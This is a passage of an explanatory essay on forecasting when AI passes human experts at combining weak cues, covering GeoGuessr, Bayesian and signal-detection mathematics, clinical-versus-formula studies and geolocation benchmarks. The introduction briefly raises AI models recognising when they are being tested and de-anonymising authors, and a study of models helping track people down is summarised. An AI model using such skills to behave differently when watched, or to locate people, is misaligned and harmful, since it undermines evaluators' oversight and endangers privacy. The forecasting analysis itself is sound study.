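# Forecasting when AI passes human experts at inference from many weak cues

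## What are weak-cue tasks, and why study them to forecast AI?

In the online game GeoGuessr, players look at a Google Street View scene and mark on a map where they think it is. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Use GeoGuessr Champion to Test Geolocation Accuracy in VLMs* describes how Radu Casapu, the game's 2025 world champion, located a road in Galicia, in north-western Spain, from one picture. A house in the distance had white walls and a red hipped roof, which made him think of Spain or Portugal. The trees around it looked like eucalyptus, which left northern Portugal or Galicia. The signposts were flat and wide, a shape common in Spain but not in Portugal, so he chose Galicia.

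None of these observations would have been enough alone. Many houses in both countries have white walls and red roofs, eucalyptus grows on several continents, and a Spanish-looking signpost could be anywhere in Spain. Each observation is a *weak cue*, evidence that shifts the odds between answers but does not settle the question by itself. Combining many weak cues into one judgement is *cue integration*. Some evidence in the game is much stronger. The car that photographed Ghana for Street View had a roof rack with black tape on one end, and a player who spots the tape needs little other evidence.

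Much expert work is like Casapu's. Radiologists combine many small clues when they read a scan, as do forensic examiners when they decide whether two photographs show the same face. AI systems now compete with the best people at several such tasks, and the record of their progress may help forecasters predict abilities that matter more for safety. For example, an AI model also has to add up small clues to work out who wrote a set of anonymous posts, or to recognise that it is in a test and not in real use.

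Casapu describes the method as "a top-down approach" that starts with roads and electricity poles, because they tend to stay the same throughout a country, and then uses vegetation, landscape and architecture to find the region. In *GeoRC*, Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026) collected 800 written explanations from Casapu and two other leading players, and most also work from coarse to fine. The players cited hundreds of different attributes, most often infrastructure, and tied each to the places where it occurs. For instance, short bollards with a vertical reflector and a black cap mean Austria or the former Yugoslavia. The players usually cited only a handful of attributes in each explanation. They often picked different ones for the same scene, yet each of the three named the right country at least 90 per cent of the time, so a scene usually contains more cues than an expert needs.

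### How GeoGuessr scores and ranks its players

A classic game has five scenes, each worth up to 5,000 points. Depending on the mode, players can move along the road, only turn and zoom, or see only a still image. The mode matters when comparing players with a machine, because players who can move collect more cues.

Haas, Skreta and colleagues (2023), in *PIGEON*, a Stanford paper on a system built to locate photographs, worked out the scoring rule by recording results from the game. For a guess that is *x* kilometres from the true spot, it is approximately

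score = 5000 · e^(−x / 1492.7)

A guess 100 km out therefore earns about 4,680 points, and one 1,000 km out about 2,560.

Serious GeoGuessr players compete in duels, where two people guess the locations of the same scenes over several rounds. Each player has a rating that rises or falls with results, by an amount that depends on the opponent's rating, much as in chess. The ratings feed into a ladder of five divisions, which are Bronze, Silver, Gold, Master and Champion. Gold, the middle division, is the lowest at which players can see their own rating. Sam Patterson, who has published matches against an AI model, is an example of a Master player. According to Willison's *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, Patterson's rating of 1188 is just short of the Champion division.

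When Haas and colleagues wrote, the Champion division held the top 0.01 per cent of players. They put the number of players at 65 million, so the division had about 6,500 members if the percentage refers to everyone who ever signed up. It includes players slightly better than Patterson as well as the few who contest world finals, so a system that beats the division's typical member may still lose to Casapu.

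AI developers have started to compare their models with these players. Anthropic's *YFCC100M Photo Geolocation*, a chart of how well Claude models locate photographs, has dashed lines for the median distance error of human GeoGuessr players, which is the distance in kilometres within which half of their guesses fell. Such lines are a *human reference*, meaning the measured human performance with which someone compares a system, including who took part and under what conditions. The chart's human figures come from Haas and colleagues, who tested players under different conditions from the models. The players located Street View scenes in live duels, while the Claude models located ordinary photographs.

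### From the beginner to the champion, and past them

The *human range* is the span of performance from an untrained person to the best recorded expert, and in GeoGuessr it is wide. Someone who had never played might guess that Casapu's road was in Italy or Mexico. *GeoAgent* (2026) had six volunteers, a mix of beginners and intermediate players, play 380 rounds. Their average errors ranged from 1,720 to 3,751 km. A single guess 1,720 km off would earn roughly 1,580 points, and one 3,751 km off would earn roughly 400. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took 42 rounds from real world championships and found that the better expert in each round averaged 4,770 points, which is what a single guess about 70 km off would earn. The gap is clearly large, but its size is only approximate, because the two groups saw different scenes and taking the better expert in each round overstates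 how well any one expert played.

Ordinary play shows the same pattern. *Geolocation with Real Human Gameplay Data* (2025) compared the top 15 per cent of players with the bottom 15 per cent and found marked gaps between them in countries including Canada, China and India. Players in general did well in Germany, France and Japan, where street signs carry a distinctive language. This is about what one would expect if expertise lies mostly in weak cues, since telling one temperate forest from another takes much more practice than recognising Japanese script.

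A *crossing* is the first time the best AI system exceeds a stated human level on a stated measure. The definition needs both because a system may pass Gold players long before it passes Champions, and it may match an expert at naming countries while still placing its pins farther from the true location.

An AI may also pass human experts without anyone noticing at the time. Suppose a company releases a model that could place Casapu's road in Galicia, and for a year no one shows it a picture of a road. The ability is then a *latent capability*, something the model can already do that nobody has yet measured or noticed. Something close to this happened with OpenAI's o3, which was already in public use when the journalist Kelsey Piper gave it a photograph of a beach and it correctly named Marina State Beach in California. In Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, the blogger Scott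 Alexander describes trying o3 on private photographs and finding some of the answers uncanny. Alexander then learned that Patterson had lost to o3 only narrowly, and wondered whether the model was far beyond people or just at the top of a human range that most of us underestimate, which is impossible to tell without measuring that range.

### Why forecasters can learn from these tasks

To determine when AI passes the best people, we need a task on which we can tell that it has. Most skilled work doesn't allow this. For example, critics could argue for decades over whether a program writes better novels than the best novelists.

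The true coordinates of a Street View scene are on file, and two photographs either show the same person or they don't. Medical images are harder to check, since the truth may come only from a later biopsy or from a panel of doctors who can be wrong, but there is usually still an answer to compare against.

The scores are also graded, which gives forecasters a trend to extrapolate. When error is measured in kilometres, they can see typical errors shrink from 2,000 km to 200 km while the system is still well below a good player's level. A pass-or-fail test would show no progress until the system passed.

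A ladder of rated players also makes the vague phrase "human level" more precise, because it divides human skill into levels that AI can pass at different dates. If a system passed Gold players in one year and Champions three years later, the interval measures how long the upper part of the human range took. Few professions rank their members this finely. Radiologists, for example, have no such ranking, which is one reason comparisons with them are harder to interpret.

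Lastly, companies mostly did not build today's general AI models for these tasks. James Hays, the Georgia Tech computer scientist who recruited Casapu for research, told the university that *vision-language models* (general AI models that take images and text and answer in text) are "surprisingly good at geolocation right out of the box". Chess programs, by contrast, were written to win at chess, so how long they took to succeed depended partly on how many people were trying. When a general model improves at locating photographs without anyone aiming at it, the improvement is a by-product of general progress. Forecasters have to worry about the same kind of by-product when it comes to recognising a test, a skill few developers would set out to teach. Some systems were built for weak-cue tasks, however. PIGEON was a specialist, trained on 400,000 Street View images, and many of the systems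 that read scans or match faces are specialists too. Developers also disclose little about their training data, so outsiders can seldom check whether a general model was trained for a particular task.

The main weakness of the evidence is how the tasks came to attention. In a comment on *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), an earlier Slate Star Codex essay by Alexander, a reader, alexsloat, points out that people only hold contests between humans and computers where both sides have a chance. Nobody holds one for compiling spreadsheets or for political charm. Photo location has the same problem and a worse one, because it became a well-known test of AI partly because o3 did so well at it. Weak-cue tasks at which AI is still hopeless get no headlines and few benchmarks. The known cases are therefore some evidence of how a crossing goes once it happens, but poor evidence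 of the share of all weak-cue tasks where AI has already passed human experts or soon will.

### Is the human range narrow or wide?

People who think about the pace of AI have held two opposing views on what happens when a system reaches the level of an ordinary person.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, expects AI to go quickly from the level of a "village idiot" to Einstein's. He thinks this step is tiny compared with the one from a mouse to a chimpanzee, and looks large to us only because we spend our lives comparing people with people. In Slate Star Codex's version of the idea, AI might reach the average person's level on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's the next day. The board game Go seemed to fit this pattern. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in an even game, but in March 2016 one beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four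 games to one.

The other expectation is that progress is slow over the last stretch, up to the level of the best experts. One reason to expect this is that a champion's extra knowledge consists of details, like the bollards with black caps, that each help with only a few scenes. Another, discussed on Slate Star Codex, is that a machine can be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so its overall score may stay within the human range for years while engineers work on the weak parts. The example given was self-driving cars, which in 2017 had quick reflexes but had trouble with ice on the road.

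Katja Grace and AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, treated this as an empirical question. The case for a fast crossing rests largely on the fact that human brains are nearly alike, so going from a dull one to a brilliant one should take little redesign. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Grace (2015) responds by comparing brains to a yard full of rocket cars built to the same design, some of which are broken and barely crawl. Fixing a broken one takes an afternoon because nearly all the design work is already in it, but an inventor whose home-made car has just reached the same crawl may be two centuries from building a rocket car. If the differences between people come largely from harmful mutations, they reflect how well the same design turned out, and they are weak evidence of how hard it is to build a better mind. This argument seems right, but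 it only removes a reason to expect a fast crossing and doesn't show that the crossing will be slow.

Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, notes that chess programs spent about four decades beating steadily better players before one beat the world champion, and that Go programs had also improved gradually. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* adds evidence that people's abilities vary widely in other areas. At one sitting of the Putnam, a mathematics contest for American undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* lists the group's later pages on how long AI took to cross the human range in chess, Go, draughts, the video game StarCraft and the detection of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Of these, only detecting diabetic retinopathy is a weak-cue task like Casapu's.

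Measuring the human range in years also avoids a problem with scores, which can make the range look narrow or wide depending on the scale. In GeoGuessr, halving an error from 2,000 km to 1,000 km gains about 1,250 points, while halving it from 100 km to 50 km gains about 160. The best players are therefore bunched together when measured by points but spread far apart when measured by ratios of distance. The date when a system's typical error first fell below a Champion player's is the same on either scale. However, whether it got there by a sudden jump depends on the scale, so claims about abruptness need more care.

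Chess may be a poor guide to photographs. A reader pointed out in a comment on Grace's second essay that a chess rating mixes general ability with years of practice, and that people may choose their competitive games because practice helps so much in them. Most of the four decades might then reflect the value of chess training. The commenter would prefer to see how quickly AI crosses the human range as general training improves, with no special training for the task. General models that locate photographs come fairly close to that test.

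The other reason comes from Grace, who allows that a few abilities went from below human level to above it in years rather than decades. Grace says the clearest cases are particularly easy or narrow problems, and gives arithmetic, easy board games and "narrow perceptual tasks" as examples. Matching two faces is arguably a narrow perceptual task. Identifying a road as being in Galicia is also perceptual, but it requires knowledge of signposts from many countries, so it is hard to say in advance whether AI should take years or decades to go from below human level to above it.

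## What does the mathematics of combining weak cues predict?

Casapu used the flat, wide signposts to decide between Spain and Portugal because they are much more common in one country than in the other. A cue's *likelihood ratio* is how many times more likely the cue is under one answer than under another. If one in ten Spanish roadside scenes had signposts of that shape, and only one in fifty Portuguese scenes did, the ratio would be 5.

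### Why independent cues multiply the odds

By Bayes' theorem, the probability of an answer A after someone has seen a cue c is

P(A | c) = P(c | A) · P(A) / P(c)

Here P(A) is the probability of A beforehand, and P(c | A) is the probability of seeing the cue if A is true. Writing the same line for a rival answer B and dividing one by the other makes P(c) cancel, which leaves

P(A | c) / P(B | c) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(c | A) / P(c | B)]

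So the odds after the cue equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A player who first thought Spain and Portugal equally likely would put the odds at 5 to 1 for Spain after noticing the signposts.

A second cue multiplies the odds again, provided the two cues are independent once the answer is fixed. Among Spanish scenes, those with the signposts must be as likely as the rest to contain eucalyptus, and the same must be true among Portuguese scenes. Many cues don't meet this condition. White walls and red roofs tend to appear on the same houses, so a player who counted them as separate cues would become too confident.

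Suppose a player starts with 100 equally likely countries, and each cue is three times as likely to appear in the true country as in any other. After k cues, the true country has a weight of 3^k and each of the 99 others has a weight of 1, so the true country's probability is 3^k / (3^k + 99).

| Cues read | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true country | 1% | 3% | 8% | 21% | 45% | 71% | 88% | 96% | 99% |

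The first two cues hardly help, while the fourth and fifth add about 25 percentage points each. If the player names the country that the cues favour, these figures are also the share of such scenes the player gets right. An AI system that went from reading three cues per scene to reading six would therefore seem to jump from poor to good, even though every cue triples the odds and so adds the same amount to the log odds.

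The gain would be smaller in real tests, because some scenes contain more readable cues than others. Suppose a system reads anywhere from zero to six cues in a scene, each number equally often, for an average of three. It would be right 34 per cent of the time. If the range shifted to three to nine cues, for an average of six, it would be right 74 per cent of the time. That 40-point gain is still large, but much smaller than the rise from 21 to 88 per cent without variation between scenes.

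### How much each extra cue adds

Many weak-cue tasks, such as matching faces, have only two possible answers, so signal detection theory applies to them. For example, an examiner might score pairs of photographs by how alike the ears look. Pairs that show one person score higher on average than pairs that show two people, but lighting, camera angle and age add noise, so the two sets of scores overlap. *Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations of the noise. A cue with a d′ of 0.5 is weak because the overlap is large.

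If the examiner adds up n equally good cues with independent noise, the distance between the averages grows n times. The noise grows only √n times, because independent errors partly cancel. Sensitivity therefore rises by a factor of √n. When some cues are better than others, the best method is to weight each by its own d′, which gives

d′ = √(d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + ...)

If the noise follows a bell curve, this is equivalent to the odds rule. Multiplying likelihood ratios is the same as adding their logarithms, and the logarithm for each cue is proportional to its d′.

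A common way to report such results is the *AUC*, the probability that a judge ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. For bell-curve noise, AUC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A single cue with a d′ of 0.5 gives an AUC of about 0.64. Four such cues give a d′ of 1 and an AUC of 0.76, sixteen give 2 and 0.92, and thirty-six give 3 and 0.98. Raising d′ from 1 to 2 thus takes twelve more cues, and raising it from 2 to 3 takes another twenty.

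### Shared noise sets a cap

In practice, the noise in different cues is rarely independent. If one of two photographs is blurred, the ears, nose and jaw all look less like those in the other, so the errors are in the same direction.

Let ρ be the correlation between the noise in any two cues. When a judge adds up n cues, the distance between the averages is still n times d′, but the variance of the noise is now n + n(n − 1)ρ, where the second term comes from the pairs of cues that err together. Dividing the distance by the square root of the variance gives

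total d′ = d′ · √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

As the number of cues grows, their combined sensitivity approaches d′/√ρ but never exceeds it, where d′ is the sensitivity of each cue and ρ is the correlation between cues. For cues with a d′ of 0.5 and a correlation of only 0.1, the limit is 1.58.

| Cues | d′ if independent | AUC | d′ if ρ = 0.1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
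| 4 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.00 | 0.92 | 1.26 | 0.81 |
| 36 | 3.00 | 0.98 | 1.41 | 0.84 |
| No limit | No limit | 1.00 | 1.58 | 0.87 |

An unlimited supply of these correlated cues provides no more information than ten independent ones, because averaging removes the noise specific to each cue but not the noise they share. This limits people and machines alike. When both look at the same blurred photograph, for example, neither can remove the blur by comparing more facial features.

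There are ways to raise the cap, though. Some shared noise comes from the judge rather than the picture, as when a tired examiner rates every feature as a bit too similar, and a machine may have less of this noise. A judge can also look for evidence with a different source of error, such as a second photograph taken on another day, or estimate how blurred the picture is and correct for it. So the cap applies to a given set of cues, and a system that finds a new kind of cue may have a higher cap.

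### How well do people combine what they see and feel?

People come close to the mathematical ideal in perception. Most of the evidence is about judging size by sight and touch at once. *Visual-haptic integration with pliers and tongs* sets out the standard model, which assumes that each sense is right on average and that the noise in each is independent and normally distributed. The best estimate is then an average that weights each sense in proportion to 1/σ², where σ² is the variance of its noise. This is equivalent to the rule for d′, because a sense's sensitivity to a fixed difference in height is that difference divided by σ.

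Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues (2005) note that earlier experiments had found that people combine sight and touch nearly optimally when the object they see and the one they feel are in the same place. In one of these experiments, from 2002, four volunteers judged which of two simulated ridges, each about 55 mm high, was taller. By touch alone, they needed a difference of about 8.5 per cent to judge reliably. By sight alone, they needed 4 per cent with a clean display and 20 per cent with the most visual noise. If people combine the two cues optimally, the weight on sight should therefore fall from about 0.82 to about 0.15 as the noise increases.

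To measure the weights people used, the experimenters made the seen and felt heights of a ridge differ by up to 6 mm, which none of the volunteers noticed. As the noise rose, the perceived height moved from near the seen height to near the felt height, about as far as the model predicted. The noise level changed at random between trials, so the volunteers must have adjusted their weights within the one second that each ridge was present. They also detected smaller differences with both senses than with either alone, and the improvement was about as large as predicted. The benefit was small when one sense was much better than the other. With the clean display, the model predicts that adding touch lowers the threshold only from 4 per cent to about 3.6 per cent.

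Allen and Goldreich (2026), in *Humans optimally integrate cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in haptic size perception*, tested how people combine two touch cues. People held a disk edge-on between thumb and forefinger, and could judge its size from the distance between their fingers and from how its curved edge pressed into the skin. Optimal weighting described their judgements better than using only the more reliable cue or a simple average of the two.

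*The Subjective Visual Vertical and the Subjective Haptic Vertical Access Different Gravity Estimates* reports an experiment in which participants judged the tilt of a bar they could both see and feel. The researchers reasoned that if sight and touch relied on one common sense of which way is down, errors in it would affect both, and this shared noise would make combining them help less than the standard model predicts.

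### Clinicians against simple formulas

Professional judgement looks much worse. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of a formula. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (Pollock) quotes the conclusion that the formula did about as well as the clinician or better in all but one of the 16 to 20 relevant studies. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) later argued that even the exception should have counted as a tie.

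One of the studies compared how well a clerk and a group of counsellors predicted the first-term grades of 162 students at the University of Minnesota. The clerk put each student's school rank and aptitude score into an equation. The counsellors had both numbers, as well as further test scores, a questionnaire about the student's interests and an interview. The extra information gave them no measurable advantage. Their predictions correlated 0.35 with the men's grades and 0.69 with the women's, against 0.45 and 0.70 for the clerk's, and the differences were not statistically significant.

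In another study, Burgess simply counted how many of 21 facts about a prisoner favoured success on parole. Of the prisoners predicted to fail by this count, 69 per cent did, compared with 30 and 51 per cent for two prison psychiatrists. The psychiatrists were slightly better at predicting success, with 85 and 80 per cent against 76, but unlike the count, they could leave out cases they found doubtful.

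Meehl was cautious about these findings. The studies included little information about how skilled the clinicians were, and nearly all the studies were about predicting success in training, reoffending or recovery from a psychosis.

How can an expert with more information fail to beat a clerk? The psychologist Egon Brunswik pictured a judge as viewing the world through a lens made of cues, and later researchers turned this *lens model* into an equation that separates the possible reasons. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, gives it as

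r = G · R_e · R_s + C · √(1 − R_e²) · √(1 − R_s²)

Here r is the correlation between the judge's answers and the truth. R_e measures how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the truth, and R_s measures how well a weighted sum predicts the judge's answers. G is the agreement between those two sums. C is the judge's skill at using anything a weighted sum misses, such as two cues that are informative only in combination.

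Goldberg applied the equation to 29 clinical psychologists, who each read the personality-test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Specialists believed that the 11 scores in each profile had to be read as a pattern, which should have favoured people over sums. For the average psychologist, G was 0.68, R_e was 0.46, R_s was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The first part of the equation is then 0.24 and the second is 0.05, which add up to the observed correlation of 0.28, apart from rounding. So the psychologists had some skill at reading patterns, but it contributed little, and they lost more by applying their own weights inconsistently.

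Goldberg then fitted a weighted sum to each psychologist's ratings, without using the true diagnoses, and compared its accuracy with that psychologist's. The weighted sum was more accurate for 86 per cent of the psychologists. When Goldberg fitted it to only a tenth of the profiles and tested it on the rest, it was still more accurate in 72 per cent of comparisons. A simpler formula, which added three of the scores and subtracted two others, reached a correlation of 0.44, while the best of the 29 psychologists reached 0.39.

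Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists raised the correlation from 0.28 to 0.35. If each psychologist is treated as a cue, the formula for correlated cues implies that their ratings correlated with each other at about 0.6. Averaging the ratings of an unlimited number of similar psychologists would therefore also give a correlation of only about 0.35. The simple formula did better because it used the scores in a way that averaging the psychologists' ratings could not reproduce.

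### Why crude weights work

Goldberg's result might mean that the imitations captured the experts' wisdom and removed their inconsistency. Dawes (1979) tested this in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* by comparing the imitations with sums whose weights were random except that each cue counted in the right direction. Dawes and a colleague, Corrigan, had built 10,000 of these random sums for each of five studies, and had also tried weighting every cue equally. The table shows the average correlation with the truth. The last column is for weights that the researchers fitted to known outcomes and then tested on new cases.

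| What was predicted | Judges | Imitations of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by professors | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
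| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

The random sums did about as well as the imitations or better in four of the five studies. The experts' own weights therefore added little, and most of the gain came from applying some sensible set of weights consistently. The judges' figure in the fourth row is uncertain because it rests on only 23 students. In the last row, adding up each ellipse's features gave a correlation of 0.97, even though the experimenters had computed its value by multiplying the features together in pairs.

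Weights matter so little because different sums of the same cues usually rank cases in much the same order. Even when two cues, X and Y, are unrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80. Equal weights beat fitted weights in three of the studies because fitted weights also pick up chance patterns in the sample. Dawes estimates that fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per cue before they reliably predict better than equal weights.

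Experts still have to supply the cues. Dawes describes a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, noted a set of features and then rated the overall severity. Their ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula based on their notes predicted survival time, so the doctors had seen the relevant signs but failed to combine them.

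Later research has mostly supported Meehl. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis published in 2000 by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than clinicians on average and substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of studies, depending on the analysis. According to Meehl's later preface, which Pollock also quotes, the meta-analysis covered 136 studies, and clinicians were more accurate in at most 5 per cent of them. In many of the others, the two were about equally accurate.

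These results may not carry over fully to tasks like locating photographs. People have a lifetime of practice at judging size by eye and hand, whereas a clinician must weigh scores on unrelated scales and may never learn how a patient fared. GeoGuessr players fall between these two cases. They see the right answer after every round, so their weights are probably better than a clinician's, and their inconsistency may reduce their accuracy less.

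### The rare cue that settles the matter

Defenders of clinical judgement reply that formulas miss unusual facts. Meehl's own example was a man who, given his habits, is very likely to go to the cinema tonight, but has just broken his leg. A formula with no term for broken legs would still predict that he will go, although any sensible person would drop the prediction. A single cue with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 outweighs six opposing cues with ratios of 3 each, which multiply to 729. Dawes recalls a hospital that stopped using the formula for telling psychosis from neurosis because it made obvious errors.

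The argument is correct about such cases, but it doesn't show that experts who overrule formulas do better overall, because they may also overrule them over facts that aren't decisive. In one of the studies Meehl reviewed, counsellors who knew the formula's prediction before making their own tended to be less accurate than the formula, though the difference was only borderline significant. The Minnesota counsellors had interviewed every student, which should have given them a good chance to find decisive facts, but the interviews brought no clear benefit.

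Decisive cues, such as the black tape on the car in Ghana, are more common in photo location, and knowing them is part of an expert's skill. They give a player an advantage over a formula with ten inputs, but much less of one over a neural network trained on hundreds of thousands of images, because the network can also learn the tape if enough of its training images show it.

### What this implies for AI and experts

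On this account, an AI system can overtake experts by using more cues in each case or by weighing them more consistently. Consistency should help most against professionals who get little feedback. Against a GeoGuessr champion, the advantage would have to come mainly from using more cues, possibly including some that people cannot detect. Nine times as many independent cues would triple sensitivity. Finely tuned weights should matter less, at least when there are only a few useful cues of similar strength.

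How much better than experts a machine can become should depend on how close the experts already are to the cap. With the correlated cues in the earlier table, an expert who reads 36 of them has an AUC of 0.84, and no machine limited to the same kind of cue can exceed 0.87. A machine could therefore pass every expert by only a small margin, which a small test might miss. If the noise is mostly independent, or experts use only a few of the available cues, the machine could do much better than they do.

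None of the formulas includes time, however. In the 100-country example, a system that learned to read one more cue per scene each year would take three years to go from 21 to 88 per cent, and one that learned a new cue each month would take three months. To predict when a crossing will happen, a forecaster also needs measurements of how quickly the sensitivity of real systems has been rising.

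## Have models passed the best players at locating photographs?

A computer first beat leading GeoGuessr players in 2023, but it was a specialist system that could only locate photographs. It is less clear whether general models have passed the best players. In one test published in autumn 2026, the strongest models did much better than players in the game's top division, but in another published that season, every model did worse than the World Cup finalists.

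### From matching photographs to choosing map cells

IM2GPS, which Alexei Efros and James Hays published in 2008, was the first modern attempt to locate photographs from anywhere on Earth. It compared a new photograph with a collection of photographs with known locations, and gave the location of the closest match. Haas and colleagues point out that covering the planet this way would need an enormous collection, because an ordinary road has no close match unless someone has photographed it or one very like it. Many researchers therefore limited themselves to smaller areas, such as a single city, or to one kind of scenery, such as mountains or beaches.

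In 2016, Google's PlaNet located photographs by choosing between areas instead of searching for a match. It divided the world into cells, and a neural network learned to estimate the probability that a photograph came from each one. Earlier networks had struggled to predict latitude and longitude directly, partly because a single point can't show that a road could be in either Portugal or southern Brazil, and a point between the two would be in the Atlantic. A network that uses cells can give each place its own probability.

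PlaNet was still far less accurate than expert players. On IM2GPS3k, a standard test set of about 3,000 photographs, it placed a quarter of them within 25 km of their true locations, and its median error was more than 750 km.

### How PIGEON works

PIGEON, a Stanford system built by Haas and colleagues, takes four pictures that together show the whole view around a spot. It estimates a probability for each of 2,203 map cells, then uses matching to narrow its guess within the most likely cells.

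Many earlier systems cut the map into rectangles, which can put a Spanish village in the same cell as a Portuguese one. The Stanford team instead started from small administrative districts and merged neighbours until each cell contained enough training pictures, never merging across a national border. Where a district had too many pictures, they split it around clusters of pictures. Borders are useful because road markings and signs change there, and some also follow rivers or mountain ranges.

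PIGEON processes pictures with CLIP, an OpenAI model already trained on 400 million captioned images. CLIP turns each picture and caption into a list of numbers. *Contrastive pretraining* adjusts the model so that a picture's list becomes more similar to that of its own caption and less similar to those of other captions. Haas and colleagues continued this training with captions they generated from each picture's location and date. The captions gave the region, the climate, the side of the road on which people drive, the compass direction and the month. To match pictures with these captions, CLIP had to learn cues that differ between places. The researchers included the month so that CLIP would not associate all snow with polar latitudes.

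Next, the network learns to assign the cell probabilities. Ordinary training would treat a guess in the neighbouring cell as no better than one on another continent, so PIGEON's training gives partial credit for near misses. Let dᵢ be the distance in kilometres from the true spot to the centre of cell i, and d₀ the distance to the centre of the correct cell. Cell i then has the weight

wᵢ = exp(−(dᵢ − d₀) / 75)

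and training minimises −Σ wᵢ · log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to cell i. The correct cell has a weight of 1. A cell whose centre is 75 km farther away has a weight of 0.37, and one 750 km farther away has almost none.

PIGEON's last step reuses the method of IM2GPS. In each of the five most likely cells, it finds the group of training pictures that looks most like the new scene, then the most similar location in that group. It chooses among the five candidates by combining their similarity with the probabilities of their cells. Its answer is therefore always a place from its training data.

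Haas and colleagues tested PIGEON on 5,000 Street View locations held out of training. They also tested simpler versions, which show how much each part contributes. Each row in the table adds one part to the row above, and the fourth also includes two minor changes.

| Version | Median error | Right country |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP choosing between cells, one picture | 148 km | 72% |
| Partial credit for near misses | 131 km | 75% |
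| Four pictures instead of one | 61 km | 88% |
| Cells that follow borders | 56 km | 89% |
| Pretraining with place captions | 50 km | 91% |
| Matching with training pictures | 45 km | 92% |

Showing the network the whole view produced by far the largest gain, as one would expect if extra cues matter more than finely tuned weights. Matching with training pictures barely changed the median error, but it raised the share of guesses within 1 km from 1.3 to 4.8 per cent. After one more small change, the final version had a median error of 44 km and averaged 4,525 points. In the most densely populated fifth of locations, where there are more signs and shops to read, its median error was below 10 km.

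### PIGEON's games against people

Haas and colleagues entered PIGEON in 458 GeoGuessr duels against opponents who did not know they were playing a program. PIGEON received four still screenshots per scene, while its opponents could move along the road for at least 15 seconds. It still comfortably outperformed the players in the Champion division. About 1.8 per cent of the scenes were within 100 metres of a training location, which is too few to explain the result. Experienced players will also have seen some of the places before.

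PIGEON then played six games against Trevor Rainbolt, one of the best-known professionals, and won them all. If the two had been equally good, PIGEON would have had a 1 in 64 chance of doing this. But six games against one professional can't show how PIGEON would have done against a World Cup winner.

These games are the cleanest available comparison between a machine and strong players, because both sides had to locate the same scenes. Judging by them, AI passed the typical Champion player in 2023, at least in the case of a specialist system on Street View. The choice of opponents matters a lot. Researchers compared another system, CPlaNet, with people in 2018, but Haas and colleagues note that top GeoGuessr players are orders of magnitude better than the people in that test.

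### General models on Flickr photographs

The largest test of general models is part of Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026). The study examines whether models could help someone track people down, and also covers text posts and linked accounts. Anthropic took 6,000 photographs from YFCC100M, a public collection from the photo-sharing site Flickr. It removed pictures that nobody could locate, such as drawings and extreme close-ups, and balanced the rest across continents. The models saw one picture at a time, without the location data stored in the file, and could not search the web or use other tools.

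Anthropic had no human results for these photographs. It used the errors of the human players in Haas and colleagues' 458 duels instead.

| Model or group of players | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| Champion players (Street View) | 151 km | – |
| Master players (Street View) | 174 km | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
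| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |
| Gold players (Street View) | 1,714 km | – |

Anthropic concluded that the best models were "approaching superhuman capabilities" at locating outdoor photographs. The models' ranking depends on the measure. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, had the same median error as Sonnet 5 but placed 1.7 times as many photographs within 1 km.

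Anthropic attributes the large gap between Opus 5 and the two Mythos models to better vision and more knowledge of the world. In one of its examples, a photograph of a pub called the Stags Head, Mythos 5 used clues other than the name to place the pub in Cape Town. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 both settled on a more famous pub of the same name in New Zealand. Sonnet 5 answered Wellington, and Opus 5 became confused and answered Melbourne. The name was a fairly strong cue that pointed to the wrong country, and of the three models only Mythos 5 gave the other cues enough weight.

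### General models in World Cup finals

The Berkeley benchmark by Mao and colleagues, from November 2026, sets a higher standard, with 42 rounds from the finals of the 2023 and 2024 GeoGuessr World Cups. Each of the 23 models started where the finalists had and could take up to 40 steps to turn, zoom or move along the road before it had to give coordinates.

Mao and colleagues write GeoGuessr's scoring rule in a form that shows how it depends on the map. For a guess *d* kilometres out on the world map, it is

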